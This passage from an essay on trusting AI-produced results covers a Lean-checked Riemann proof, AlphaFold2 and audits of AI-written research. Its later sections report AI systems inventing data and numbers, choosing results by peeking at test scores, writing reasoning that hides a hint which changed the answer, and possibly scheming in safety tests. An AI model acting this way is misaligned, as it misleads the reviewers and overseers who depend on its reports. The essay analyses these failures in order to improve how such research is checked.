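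This hardly matters to a reviewer who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to a mathematician who wants to cite the paper's stronger estimate or use its method, because Lean has checked neither. The Riemann proof had no paper, so the problem did not arise there. It will arise as people and AI systems write explanations of that proof, since a fluent explanation of a correct proof can be wrong.

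### Explaining the Riemann proof

Three AI-assisted results involving Alpöge appeared on 20 November. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked them by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a proof that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down in finite time. It had a readable paper and a Lean version. Next was a similar proof for the Navier-Stokes equations, without the outside force used in some earlier results. Its general strategy was clear, but the paper still needed proper writing. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last because it existed only in Lean. All three had Lean proofs, so the ranking did not depend on how certain they were.

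People do have an outline of the Riemann proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide to the code, divides it into three steps:

1. An arithmetic argument shows that certain sums over prime numbers stay below a limit throughout some very long ranges. A range that starts at 10,000, for example, runs to 1,000,000.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with a real part above ½, these sums would have to break the limit. So there is no such zero.
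3. The zeros that matter come in pairs that mirror each other across the line at ½. Since there are none on one side, there are none on the other.

Mathematicians have long understood arguments like the second and third steps. The new difficulty is in the first, which uses a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with proposing that the chain's length be about the square root of the length of the sum, so a sum over numbers up to a million would need about a thousand lifts. Alpöge had guided the work towards this idea by analogy with a simpler setting, but reports having little mastery of the theory behind this step. So at the time of release, nobody could have defended the hardest step in front of an audience.

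The proof has been shortened quickly. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026), which follows the code through its versions, cites a proposal from 22 November that would remove 101,512 files by merging them and by collapsing 28,169 "thin wrappers", which add almost nothing to the results inside them. The much shorter rewrite came three days later, and its compact edition is about 150 times smaller than the original.

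Explaining the proof has been slower. Michael Rubinstein's 265-page guide, according to Fukui, reduces the central inequality to thirteen assumptions that it does not prove. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) offered a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* but did not prove the key arithmetic bound. Both texts make the parts around the first step easier to follow but still rely on the Lean code for the hardest part of that step. Three other mathematicians have proposed a public collaboration to write a complete proof that people can read.

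Fukui calls what remains an "understanding debt", because mathematicians cannot apply the method to another problem until someone understands why it works. That gap in understanding does not have to last long. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had already worked out how an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis works. For now, the Riemann proof is a clear case of what Heidari and Mohseni would label verified but not yet understood.

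### Does the kernel's verdict give us knowledge?

Nobody has surveyed the Riemann proof, so someone who agrees with Tymoczko about the four-colour theorem would say that we know the hypothesis only by experiment. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, argue that a proof checker can give us *a priori* knowledge, which does not rest on observation. They build on the philosopher Tyler Burge, and their argument goes roughly like this:

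1. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma yesterday may rely on it today. This is not an experiment on the mathematician's brain. People may trust their memory when they reason, unless they have grounds to doubt it.
2. A computer can play the same part if it carries out reasoning that people understand and could in principle do themselves. Appel and Haken could say at any moment which map their program was checking, and how.
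3. A language model does not qualify, because nobody can say how it reaches its answers. It is like a mathematical genius whose explanations no one can follow. A good track record gives us some reason to believe the genius, but not mathematical knowledge.
4. A proof checker does qualify, since it tests each step as a person would. If it accepts a proof, we know a priori that a correct proof exists, even if a language model wrote it and it is too long for anyone to read.

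This explains well why mathematicians could ignore how Claude works and still accept what it produced. The weak point is the phrase "unless they have grounds to doubt it", because after July everyone who followed the news had grounds to doubt Lean's kernel. To restore their confidence, people corrected the fault, ran other checkers and confirmed that the results agreed, which looks a lot like gathering evidence about a piece of equipment. Most number theorists also cannot say what the kernel is doing at each step, as Breitner can, so they depend on Breitner in the way Hardwig's physicists depended on one another.

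Duede and Davey could reply that a mathematician who finds a mistake in yesterday's notes also rechecks them, and that the theorem still rests on the reasoning rather than on the rechecking. That seems right, but a reviewer doesn't need to settle whether the knowledge is a priori, because either way the reviewer is justified in accepting the theorem and somebody has to keep looking for faults in the checker.

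### Answers and solutions

Duede is also one of the strongest critics of proofs that exist only in Lean. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a *logical* proof, which is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an *intelligible* proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and use. The two used to go together, because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. AI systems can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede call a result with only a logical proof an "answer" and reserve "solution" for a result with both. They point out that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, says it wants proofs because they provide understanding as well as certainty.

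In the same essay, De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof "secures certainty". If it does, a reviewer can be justified in believing the theorem before anyone understands it, and they are defending a standard for when a problem is finished. Duede's two positions are then consistent.

De Toffoli and Duede go further in their article on the Riemann proof, requiring a shareable proof that a mathematician can check alone. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a related complaint in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but regards his belief as basically an appeal to authority, since he has not convinced himself by studying them.

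The best reply is that a formal proof can be shared in a different sense. Someone who doubts Sutherland's report can rerun the check with a program they choose or write themselves, so they don't have to trust Sutherland, Alpöge or Anthropic. They would still rely on software, but readers of a conventional proof rely on dozens of cited papers they have never checked.

People may also find an intelligible proof later. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests that an incomprehensible proof may have a comprehensible equivalent, which people can reach by compressing the original, for instance by naming a recurring pattern. The Riemann code has shrunk, which supports this, but at 113,000 lines it is still far too long to serve as an explanation, and a very short proof can also be cryptic.

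### Specification, regress and utility

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper on the social life of proofs, think OpenAI's release confirmed what they wrote then. They make three objections to machine-checked proofs.

On specification, DeMillo and Lipton object that a proof is no better than its definitions. In 1750 Euler stated that the numbers of corners (*V*), edges (*E*) and faces (*F*) of a solid satisfy *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they worked out which solids the formula covered. DeMillo and Lipton fear that an AI system will prove a distorted version of a problem and that nobody will notice.

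This is a serious objection to the Connes result and to any paper whose code has its own definitions. It is a much weaker objection to the Riemann proof, because people can also test a statement by deriving familiar consequences from it. Fukui reports that Sutherland used separately formalised results to connect Alpöge's theorem with inequalities that do not involve zeros. In one of these, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, the sum of the divisors of a number *n* should never exceed *H* + *eᴴ* ln *H*, where *H* = 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*n*. For 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.3. Someone who has never heard of the zeta function can check that this inequality is stated correctly, and a badly distorted version of the Riemann hypothesis would be unlikely to imply it.

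People who rely on a machine-checked proof have to trust the checker, the compiler it needs, and the operating system the compiler needs. DeMillo and Lipton raise this regress objection, and they are right about all three. They are wrong to add that mathematicians must trust the language model that wrote the proof, since the kernel would reject a bad proof whatever its source. They also warn that one false result in a shared library would let people prove anything, and that the danger grows as more code depends on it. But machine checking doesn't have to give certainty to be more reliable than a tired referee. Running con-leche and con-ron together removes some of the dependencies they worry about, and because the proofs are stored, people can recheck them all whenever someone finds a fault.

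DeMillo and Lipton ask what use a proof is if nobody can read it. They write that a checked proof transmits a single bit of information, whether it was verified. That bit can be very useful. One well-known test shows that a number is prime by trying a list of smaller numbers against it. For a 100-digit number, about 106,000 trials are enough if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof covers the version of the hypothesis that this test needs, so the trials now prove outright that a number is prime. A programmer who uses the test needs to know only that the theorem is true.

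Mathematicians who want new methods need more than that. DeMillo and Lipton sensibly challenge AI companies to choose one result, submit it to an ordinary mathematics meeting, and send someone who can explain it and answer questions from the audience. This would show whether anyone is ready to teach the result, though it would do little to test whether a formally checked theorem is true. Many people want to learn. When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the Riemann proof in Cambridge, Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reported that the talk "nearly burst the lecture theatre".

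## Whether an AI system can take a colleague's place

Mathematicians could accept Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Claude, because proof checkers tested every step. Most of science has no such program. A biologist who has an AI system sort 100,000 images of cells can recheck a few hundred, but has to accept the rest much as if a colleague had sorted them. Koskinen argues that an AI system cannot take a colleague's place here, and that the accepted account of how scientists depend on each other therefore doesn't cover science that uses AI.

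### Koskinen's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Joint research needs trust between scientists, because nobody can check everything their colleagues do.
2. A person can trust only an agent who can take responsibility. Anything else, a person can merely rely on.
3. Scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand if someone they can trust understands it and takes responsibility for it.
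4. Some AI systems are essentially opaque, so nobody can fully understand how they reach their results.
5. So when scientists depend on such a system, there is nobody they can trust in the way that joint research requires.

The first premise comes from Hardwig and the philosophers who followed him. One of them, Torsten Wilholt, adds that scientists have to trust the value judgements in their colleagues' work, such as how readily to call a doubtful cell cancerous.

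Koskinen supports the second premise with the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction that trust can be betrayed, while reliance can only be disappointed. A climber may never question a rope, but a rope that breaks hasn't betrayed the climber, although its manufacturer has if it skipped the safety tests. Similarly, people who cross a bridge trust its engineers, and a biologist who can't explain how a microscope works trusts the people who can.

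This is harder with a neural network. The engineers who built an image classifier chose its design and training data, but they don't know what in an image leads to a given label. Koskinen describes a printed patch that looks to people like a small jumble of colours but makes image classifiers report a toaster in almost any scene. The patch's inventors could only suggest why. If training has led a classifier to count doubtful cells as healthy, no person made that decision or can defend it.

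Koskinen does not conclude that scientists should stop using such systems, and sees no problem if they use one to get ideas that they then justify another way. The difficulty arises when they accept the output itself as a finding.

### Three ways out

Koskinen considers three theories of how people think with instruments that might have saved the accepted account. Ronald Giere held that the Hubble Space Telescope, its computers and its scientists produce knowledge together, but that only the people are agents. When something goes wrong, someone was usually responsible for the faulty part. But nobody can be responsible for fully understanding an opaque classifier. On Giere's theory, Koskinen says, the classifier becomes a "quasi-agent" that scientists depend on as they would on a colleague, although it can't be held responsible for its work.

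Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard accept that a person and an instrument can form a single agent, provided that the person can respond when something goes wrong. A scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but might never notice that it mislabels 3 per cent of the cells from one hospital.

Andy Clark drops this condition because people use their memories without monitoring how memory works, and he sees no reason to demand more of a tool that has become part of someone's thinking. Koskinen replies that science does demand more, even of memory, since historians don't accept recollections without question. A scientist may get an idea from a hunch that nobody can explain, but must then offer a justification that others can inspect. If a result comes from an opaque system, the scientist may have no such justification.

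The demand for a public justification is the strongest part of Koskinen's case because it doesn't require anyone to know what happens inside a mind or a machine. The objections to Giere and to Palermos and Pritchard are weaker because they rest on the assumption that nobody can take responsibility for a system without fully understanding it.

### Responsibility without full understanding

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, rejects that assumption. Taking responsibility for a system could mean understanding everything inside it that matters to its output, or it could mean being able to design, monitor and control the system so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Developers can often exercise this kind of control even when nobody has that understanding.

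Peters gives two examples against the stricter meaning. Parents are usually liable for damage their three-year-old causes, although they can't follow what happens in the child's brain. Researchers also don't fully understand their own thinking, so if responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for their own conclusions.

The first example proves less than Peters needs, because a parent who pays for a neighbour's window takes responsibility but gives the neighbour no reason to believe the child's account of how it broke. The second example is stronger. Scientists have trusted each other because of training, record-keeping and review, without knowing how their colleagues' minds worked. Peters points out that developers can put similar controls around an AI system and let independent auditors check them. Peters also worries that Koskinen's view makes it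 too easy for AI companies to avoid responsibility, since a company could say that nobody is responsible for a system nobody understands.

Scientists can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a model simple enough to read. When the data are meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure, these models often predict about as well as neural networks, but images and protein sequences don't consist of measurements like these.

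### AlphaFold2

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses AlphaFold2, the 2021 version of DeepMind's protein program, as a counterexample to Koskinen. Ortmann argues that scientists may rely on an opaque system if people have shown by experiment that it is reliable for the purpose at hand. The scientists still need to trust someone, but they can trust the researchers who tested the system, even if those researchers don't know how it works inside.

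A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. AlphaFold2 predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids. Experiments can reveal it too, but they are slow and expensive. They had produced only about 170,000 structures by 2020, whereas AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million by 2024.

The main test of such programs is CASP, a competition that has run every two years since 1994. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that the organisers typically send out the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not released. Competitors have three weeks to return their predictions, and they can't tune their programs to the answers because the answers aren't public. The organisers also choose proteins that are harder than average.

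To score a prediction, assessors compare the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid with its position in the experimental structure. They calculate the percentage of these atoms that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of the right place, then average the four figures. Percentages of 60, 80, 94 and 98 give a score of 83. According to *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, AlphaFold2 came first in the 2020 competition. Its result was two to three times the runner-up's on a measure of how far each group stood above the average. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), members of the assessment team, write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that AlphaFold2's models were often essentially indistinguishable from experimental structures. DeepMind's own paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction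 with AlphaFold*, reports similar accuracy on a large sample of structures deposited after the cut-off date for the program's training data.

AlphaFold2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score estimates how closely the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours would match those in an experimental structure, which is different from the probability that the prediction is right. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* compared the estimates with the real figures for 10,215 protein chains and found that they agreed well. A biologist can therefore use the compact core of a protein, where the scores are typically high, and ignore a floppy stretch where they are low. The score is local, so two high-scoring regions may still be in the wrong position relative to each other. The score can also be wrong. In one protein, crystallographers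 found two amino acids with scores above 90 whose predicted side chains pointed the wrong way.

### Why biologists use structures that nobody can explain

Nobody has extracted a general law of protein folding from AlphaFold. *Starting at Go* compares the situation to astronomy after Kepler, who could predict the orbits of planets long before Newton explained them. Biologists adopted AlphaFold without waiting for such an explanation. *Scientific slop* reports that they have cited it nearly 50,000 times and built it into their laboratories and teaching.

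Some of this use fits Koskinen's account well. An X-ray experiment on a protein crystal records how strongly the rays scatter but loses information about their phase, which is needed to reconstruct the structure. A predicted structure that is close enough to the real one can supply a first guess at the phases, and researchers can then use the data to find where the prediction is wrong. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that this has worked even when every known structure had failed as a starting point. Used this way, the prediction is a hypothesis, as Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) call it in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*.

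Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, observes that most scientists take the protein structures AlphaFold predicts at face value. A drug company may use a predicted structure to design molecules and then test the molecules in the laboratory without testing the structure. Zakharova doubts that a good track record is enough to make one untested prediction scientific knowledge. A person with one of a million lottery tickets has excellent reason to expect to lose, but doesn't know that the ticket will lose. Zakharova still concludes that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, and gives up the idea that such knowledge must be accessible to at least one human.

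The lottery comparison is weaker than it looks, because every ticket has the same odds, whereas AlphaFold2's scores vary between structures and even between parts of the same structure. A reviewer also needs only a justification for accepting the structure, which a well-tested method can provide even if it is unsettled whether the result counts as knowledge.

So Ortmann seems right about AlphaFold2. Koskinen's first two premises still hold, because biologists trust the people who run CASP, and those people can answer for how they ran it. The third premise is too strict, because scientists may also rely on an instrument that nobody understands if responsible people have tested it for the use in question. But few AI systems can be tested this well. AlphaFold2 had many solved structures to learn from, and experimenters kept producing new ones to test it on. A system that proposes why a disease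 develops has no comparable supply of known answers.

### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Developers can train many networks that do equally well on the same test but behave differently on new data. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, therefore denies that past accuracy alone justifies relying on a network, and asks whether scientists could rely on one for the same reasons they rely on instruments or experts.

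| What scientists rely on | Why they may rely on it | Why a neural network is different |
|---|---|---|
| A Geiger counter | Radiation physically causes the reading | The network is a mathematical function, with no such causal link to what it describes |
| A computer simulation | People know which principles it applies and when they hold | Nobody knows which principles the network has learned |
| A mathematician | Other experts can evaluate the reasons for the theorem | If the network has reasons, nobody can evaluate them |

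People don't always need to understand an instrument of the first kind to rely on it. Seventeenth-century astronomers didn't know how lenses magnify, but they could depend on a telescope once they had learned the conditions under which it worked, because light behaves the same way whether or not anyone has a theory of it. Learning the conditions under which a network works doesn't give the same assurance, because its behaviour comes from what it learned in training.

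Duede argues that scientists need a new kind of justification for relying on neural networks, not that they are wrong to rely on them. The most promising way Duede sees to get one is to run experiments on the networks, as scientists do on anything else they don't understand. A good example is *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, which tested AlphaFold 3 (2024) by changing up to 40 per cent of a protein's amino acids, including changes meant to make the real protein unstable. The predicted structures stayed the same. The program's confidence scores also identified the most accurate structure at most 35 per cent of the time.

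This doesn't invalidate the blind test results, which involved an earlier version and mostly ordinary proteins. Still, a biologist shouldn't conclude from an unchanged prediction that a mutation won't wreck a protein. Someone who knew what the network had learned might have foreseen this failure, but without that knowledge, people had to think of the right test to find it.

### Where the understanding is

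Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but they don't think it makes an AI system equivalent to a colleague. When a laboratory depends on a crystallographer to interpret its data, the others may not understand how the crystallographer worked out the structure, but one member of the community does. They can question that person, and a rival can contest the answer. If nobody understands why AlphaFold predicts a particular fold, there is no one for the laboratory or anyone else to question.

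One could object that science loses understanding all the time, since few researchers now work out by hand what their statistical software calculates. Heidari and Mohseni reply that the understanding usually passed to someone else, such as the people who write the software. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can carry out a whole project, including the criticism that would have exposed its errors.

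Heidari and Mohseni also consider counting AI systems as members of the scientific community. They do not rule this out, because communities decide who counts as a member and have changed their criteria before. For now, AI systems have no reputation to lose, and nobody can discipline them as a university disciplines a researcher, although people can hold their developers to account. But Heidari and Mohseni want science to preserve human understanding, so in their view even full membership would not let an AI system take a human colleague's place.

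*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a community has lost some of its intellectual freedom if it depends entirely on systems it cannot question, replace or govern, however reliable those systems are.

These are good reasons to study AI-produced results and to keep training people who can study them, but weaker reasons to reject a particular result. A biologist can be justified in using a predicted structure today and still think it would be a disaster if, in thirty years, nobody could solve a structure by experiment.

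### What questioning can establish

Koskinen and Duede were writing about systems that return a label or a number, and AlphaFold2 returns a protein structure. Many current systems also write out reasons and answer questions about them. This weakens Duede's contrast between AI systems and experts, because people can now evaluate at least the written reasons.

Suppose an AI system analyses a drug trial and leaves out 12 patients. When a reviewer asks why, the system answers that their blood-pressure monitors had failed. The reviewer can look up the monitors' records. If they confirm the failures, the reviewer has a reason for the exclusion that no longer depends on the system. The reviewer can also ask the system how including the 12 patients would change the result, then rerun the analysis to check the answer. Questioning the system and checking its answers in this way can expose errors and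 give its output the kind of public justification that Koskinen asks for.

But the reviewer may also ask whether the system tried other exclusions first, which facts about the patients can't answer. A colleague's "no" would be some evidence, because a colleague caught lying could lose their job. The system faces no comparable penalty, so the reviewer needs a record of every analysis it ran.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

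An explanation is *faithful* if it gives the reasons that produced the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some of its internal steps estimated the sum, while others worked out that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

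Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that a mismatch between a model's explanation and the method it used need not matter, because explanations in science give colleagues what they need to assess a claim, and human researchers can't reliably report their own thinking either. This is clearly right for the sum, since the school method shows that the answer is 95 whether or not the model used it. The same is true of a written proof.

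An unfaithful explanation is more harmful when it hides an influence that readers would want to know about. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. A person who read the reasoning to find out what had influenced the answer would usually have missed the hint. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer can't assume so without a similar test.

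The chatbot that silently corrected a bad factorisation for Bastounis and his colleagues left out something similar, but there Lean had checked the theorem.

In the drug trial, an omission like this could make the result worthless. Suppose the laboratory's instructions mention that the team expects the drug to work, which leads the system to try 20 sets of exclusions and keep the one that most favours the drug. It might give a sensible reason for each exclusion that survives checking. The reader would still be misled, because the strength of the evidence depends on how the system chose those exclusions. Singer and Garzino Demo's argument therefore works much better for proofs than for statistics.

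One proposal is to have several AI models with different designs and training criticise one another, and to use the record of their debate as the explanation. The variety should help, but the critics would be better at exposing bad reasons than hidden influences, because they would read the same plausible-sounding reasons as everyone else.

A better way to find a hidden influence is to delete the sentence about what the team expects and run the same system again from the start, several times if its answers vary. If the exclusions change consistently, the sentence was affecting them, whatever reasons the system gave. A reviewer can't do this with a colleague, because the colleague can't forget what the team was hoping to find.

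## What a single reviewer can check in AI-written empirical research

A reviewer who wants to rerun an AI system with one sentence of its instructions deleted must be given the system, the instructions and the data. Most reviewers get only a paper and perhaps some code, so they have to judge a data analysis, a simulation or a machine-learning experiment from what the authors chose to show.

### What the paper leaves out

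Suppose an AI system writes a paper about a program that predicts from a chest X-ray whether a patient will need intensive care. The program was right about 61 of the 100 test patients, half of whom needed intensive care. The reviewer sees a description of the method, a graph and the figure of 61. If the code is available, the reviewer can also see how the system calculated that figure.

A program that was only guessing would get 61 or more right about 2 per cent of the time. But if the system wrote 50 such programs and kept the best, like the physicists who try 20 ways of selecting their data, the best one would typically get about 61 right. The final code would look the same whether the system wrote one version or 50.

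The choice of measure can mislead in a similar way. If only 50 patients in 1,000 need intensive care, a program that always answers "no" is right 95 per cent of the time but finds none of them. A reviewer who knows how rare the condition is will ask for a better measure, but still can't tell whether the AI system chose accuracy in advance or after seeing the program do badly on other measures. The system may also have dropped the hardest X-rays after a disappointing first run.

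People do all of these things too, but their colleagues may notice. When an agent works alone for days, nobody sees what it discards, so Mo wants research tools to record every step automatically.

### Audits of AI-written research

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested a system from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. They gave it a simple program for recommending films and asked for ways to reduce the program's energy use. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven produced manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment should have compared four settings of a method but used the same setting every time. The energy saving claimed in another manuscript was based on training taking 115 seconds instead of 116, although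 the program used more memory. Each manuscript cost about $6 in language model fees and took 3.5 hours of human work.

A careful reader could have questioned the energy claim from the manuscript alone, but would probably have needed the code to find the repeated setting. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for faults that are even harder to see. They tested Agent Laboratory and a later version of the AI Scientist on an invented task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so the answers could not have been in the systems' training data.

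In one experiment, researchers secretly made 20 or 30 per cent of the test answers wrong, so an honest score could not be much above 80 or 70 per cent. The AI Scientist still reported 97 per cent or more in four of its 20 runs. It had sometimes made up its own data or used only part of the data supplied, but it had not looked at the test answers. The finished papers did not always disclose these changes to the data.

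Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which result to report. Researchers normally choose between versions of a program on practice data and use the test data once, at the end, because a test score used to choose a version no longer gives a fair estimate of how good that version is. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments and swapped their test scores, so that the version with the best practice scores now had the worst test score. Before the swap, the AI Scientist chose the version with the best practice scores 82 per cent of the time. Afterwards, it chose that version 31.5 per cent of the time and the version with the worst practice scores 49 per cent of the time. It was therefore using the test scores to choose which version to report.

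Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect such faults as a reviewer. For each of four kinds of fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. They had planted some of the faults themselves. The model was right 51 per cent of the time when it had only the paper, which is about what guessing would achieve, and 74 per cent of the time when it had the code and the logs, which record what the system did at each step.

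Even 74 per cent leaves people a lot of work. With the full records, the model caught 78 per cent of the faulty projects but also flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones. If 200 of 1,000 papers were faulty, the model would flag about 157 of those and 240 sound ones, and someone would have to work out which of the flagged papers were faulty.

Reviewers often don't get those records. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 research systems and found a "verification gap" between what the systems produce and what anyone can check. The developers of 20 systems had released code, though Ding and colleagues did not test whether it runs. Only nine had released either execution logs or the random seeds, which fix a program's chance choices so that others can repeat a run exactly. Sixteen disclosed how they selected the results they reported, but this figure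 is less certain because a second coder, who labelled ten of the systems from their abstracts, agreed with the first on disclosure of selection only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for released materials.

### Which findings are out of date?

Beel and colleagues ran the AI Scientist on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Luo and colleagues also used models far behind today's. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that the AI Scientist's papers improve when it runs on better models, although an automated reviewer scored them. Crashed experiments and invented numbers are therefore probably much rarer now.

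A more capable system can try more versions and write a more persuasive account of the one it selects, so better models don't solve the problem of discarded runs. A newer AI reviewer would probably find more in the logs than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but no reviewer can work out from the number 61 how many versions the system tried first.

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 short papers about AI in 417 hours. Fifty-five volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers, and had to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw output. They reported integrity problems, such as invented citations or results they could not verify, in 39 papers. The average rating was 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 means good enough to accept.

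The volunteers often disagreed. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, only 28 per cent got the same rating from every reviewer, and for 4 per cent one reviewer gave a 0 and another a 6. Tang and colleagues point out that reviewers at the main machine-learning conferences disagree about as much. In both settings, a paper's outcome can depend on which reviewer it gets. It is also unclear how many problems the volunteers missed, because nobody had planted known problems in the papers.

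### When the reviewer is wrong

These audits assume that the people checking know better than the system, but *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found cases where they didn't. Physicists contributed 50 unpublished research problems with hard-to-guess answers. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for an average of less than $3 each.

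Astra's score was lower at first because several of its answers differed from the experts'. When the experts rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. Astra's one remaining wrong answer was to a problem that no other system solved either, and whose solution depends partly on a play on the problem's wording.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same thing on a larger scale. Physicists, mostly at Yale, went through six widely used physics tests and traced 308 errors to their source. The model was wrong in only 19 cases. Faults in the questions or reference answers caused 194 of the errors, and grading mistakes caused 95. One marking program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer expressed the same quantity as √6*P*/18.

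A reviewer who disagrees with a stronger system should therefore be slow to reject its answer. Suppose the system is right 98 per cent of the time, as Astra was, and a reviewer working alone is right 95 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, then in 10,000 problems only the system will be right on 490 and only the reviewer will be right on 190. When they disagree and one of them is right, it is the system 72 per cent of the time.

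The disagreement is still useful because it raises the chance that the system is wrong from 2 per cent to about 28 per cent, which makes the result well worth an afternoon of checking. In TheoPhysEval, people resolved the disagreements by going back over the calculations. The experts found it harder to reach the right answer than to understand why it was right, and they could recognise their own mistakes once they knew where to look.

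A weaker reviewer who can't do the physics can also catch some errors. In one of Ansari and colleagues' examples, the task was to add three numbers. In all four attempts the model correctly found the numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but then added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead. In TheoPhysEval, Claude Opus 5.5 once used the starting data from a related paper instead of the data in the question. Anyone who carefully compared the answer with the question could have noticed either mistake.

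Both studies graded only final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another collection of physics problems, warns that numerical agreement alone does not show that an analytical argument is valid. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the two answers have a common source, and some of the TheoPhysEval experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions. Most importantly, experts could eventually agree on an answer to each of these problems.

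### Research that no single test settles

In much of social science and medicine, experts can analyse the same data in several defensible ways and get different answers. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) cites a study in which researchers used the same data to ask whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Those who opposed immigration tended to conclude that it does, and those who favoured it the opposite. When experimenters gave AI agents opposing beliefs, the agents also often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, in political science, public health, psychology and biology.

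A person who reviews the method of one AI-written report might correctly find nothing wrong with it and still not know that an equally sound report reached the opposite conclusion. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), 86 per cent of the reports in an experiment by Bertran and colleagues passed an AI reviewer's check for sound method, yet the conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams.

Agents can produce many analyses with little effort, which lets researchers publish the most convenient one or show how much the answer varies. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) recommends that AI-written analyses come with results from a range of reasonable methods and with the instructions the agents received. A reviewer could then see, for example, whether a drug appeared to work in 95 of 100 analyses or in 55.

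AI safety research can be harder to judge. Suppose a company wants to know whether its next model would secretly pursue its own goals. It can't safely find out by releasing the model where it could do serious harm. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at the UK's AI Security Institute, explain that researchers must instead use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies about the new model. They argue that people make systematic mistakes in such judgements.

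They expect such mistakes to be harder to spot when AI agents do the research. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people overlook. Agents also make mistakes that a human researcher probably wouldn't, such as putting "scheming" in the name of a test file that the model under test can see.

Even correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose ten studies each have a 50 per cent chance of failing to detect that a model is dangerous. If they are independent, all ten will fail about once in 1,000 cases. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and none of them works if it is false, the chance that all ten fail is at least 10 per cent. A reviewer who checked each study separately could find nothing wrong and still be far too confident that the model was safe.

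This is an argument, and there is little direct evidence about how well people judge AI-written safety research. Thirteen of the 166 FARS papers were about AI safety and alignment, but the ratings above cover all topics together. Judging a short experiment is also easier than judging whether a model is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues propose a better test, in which an AI agent hides errors in research papers and people try to find them with AI assistance.

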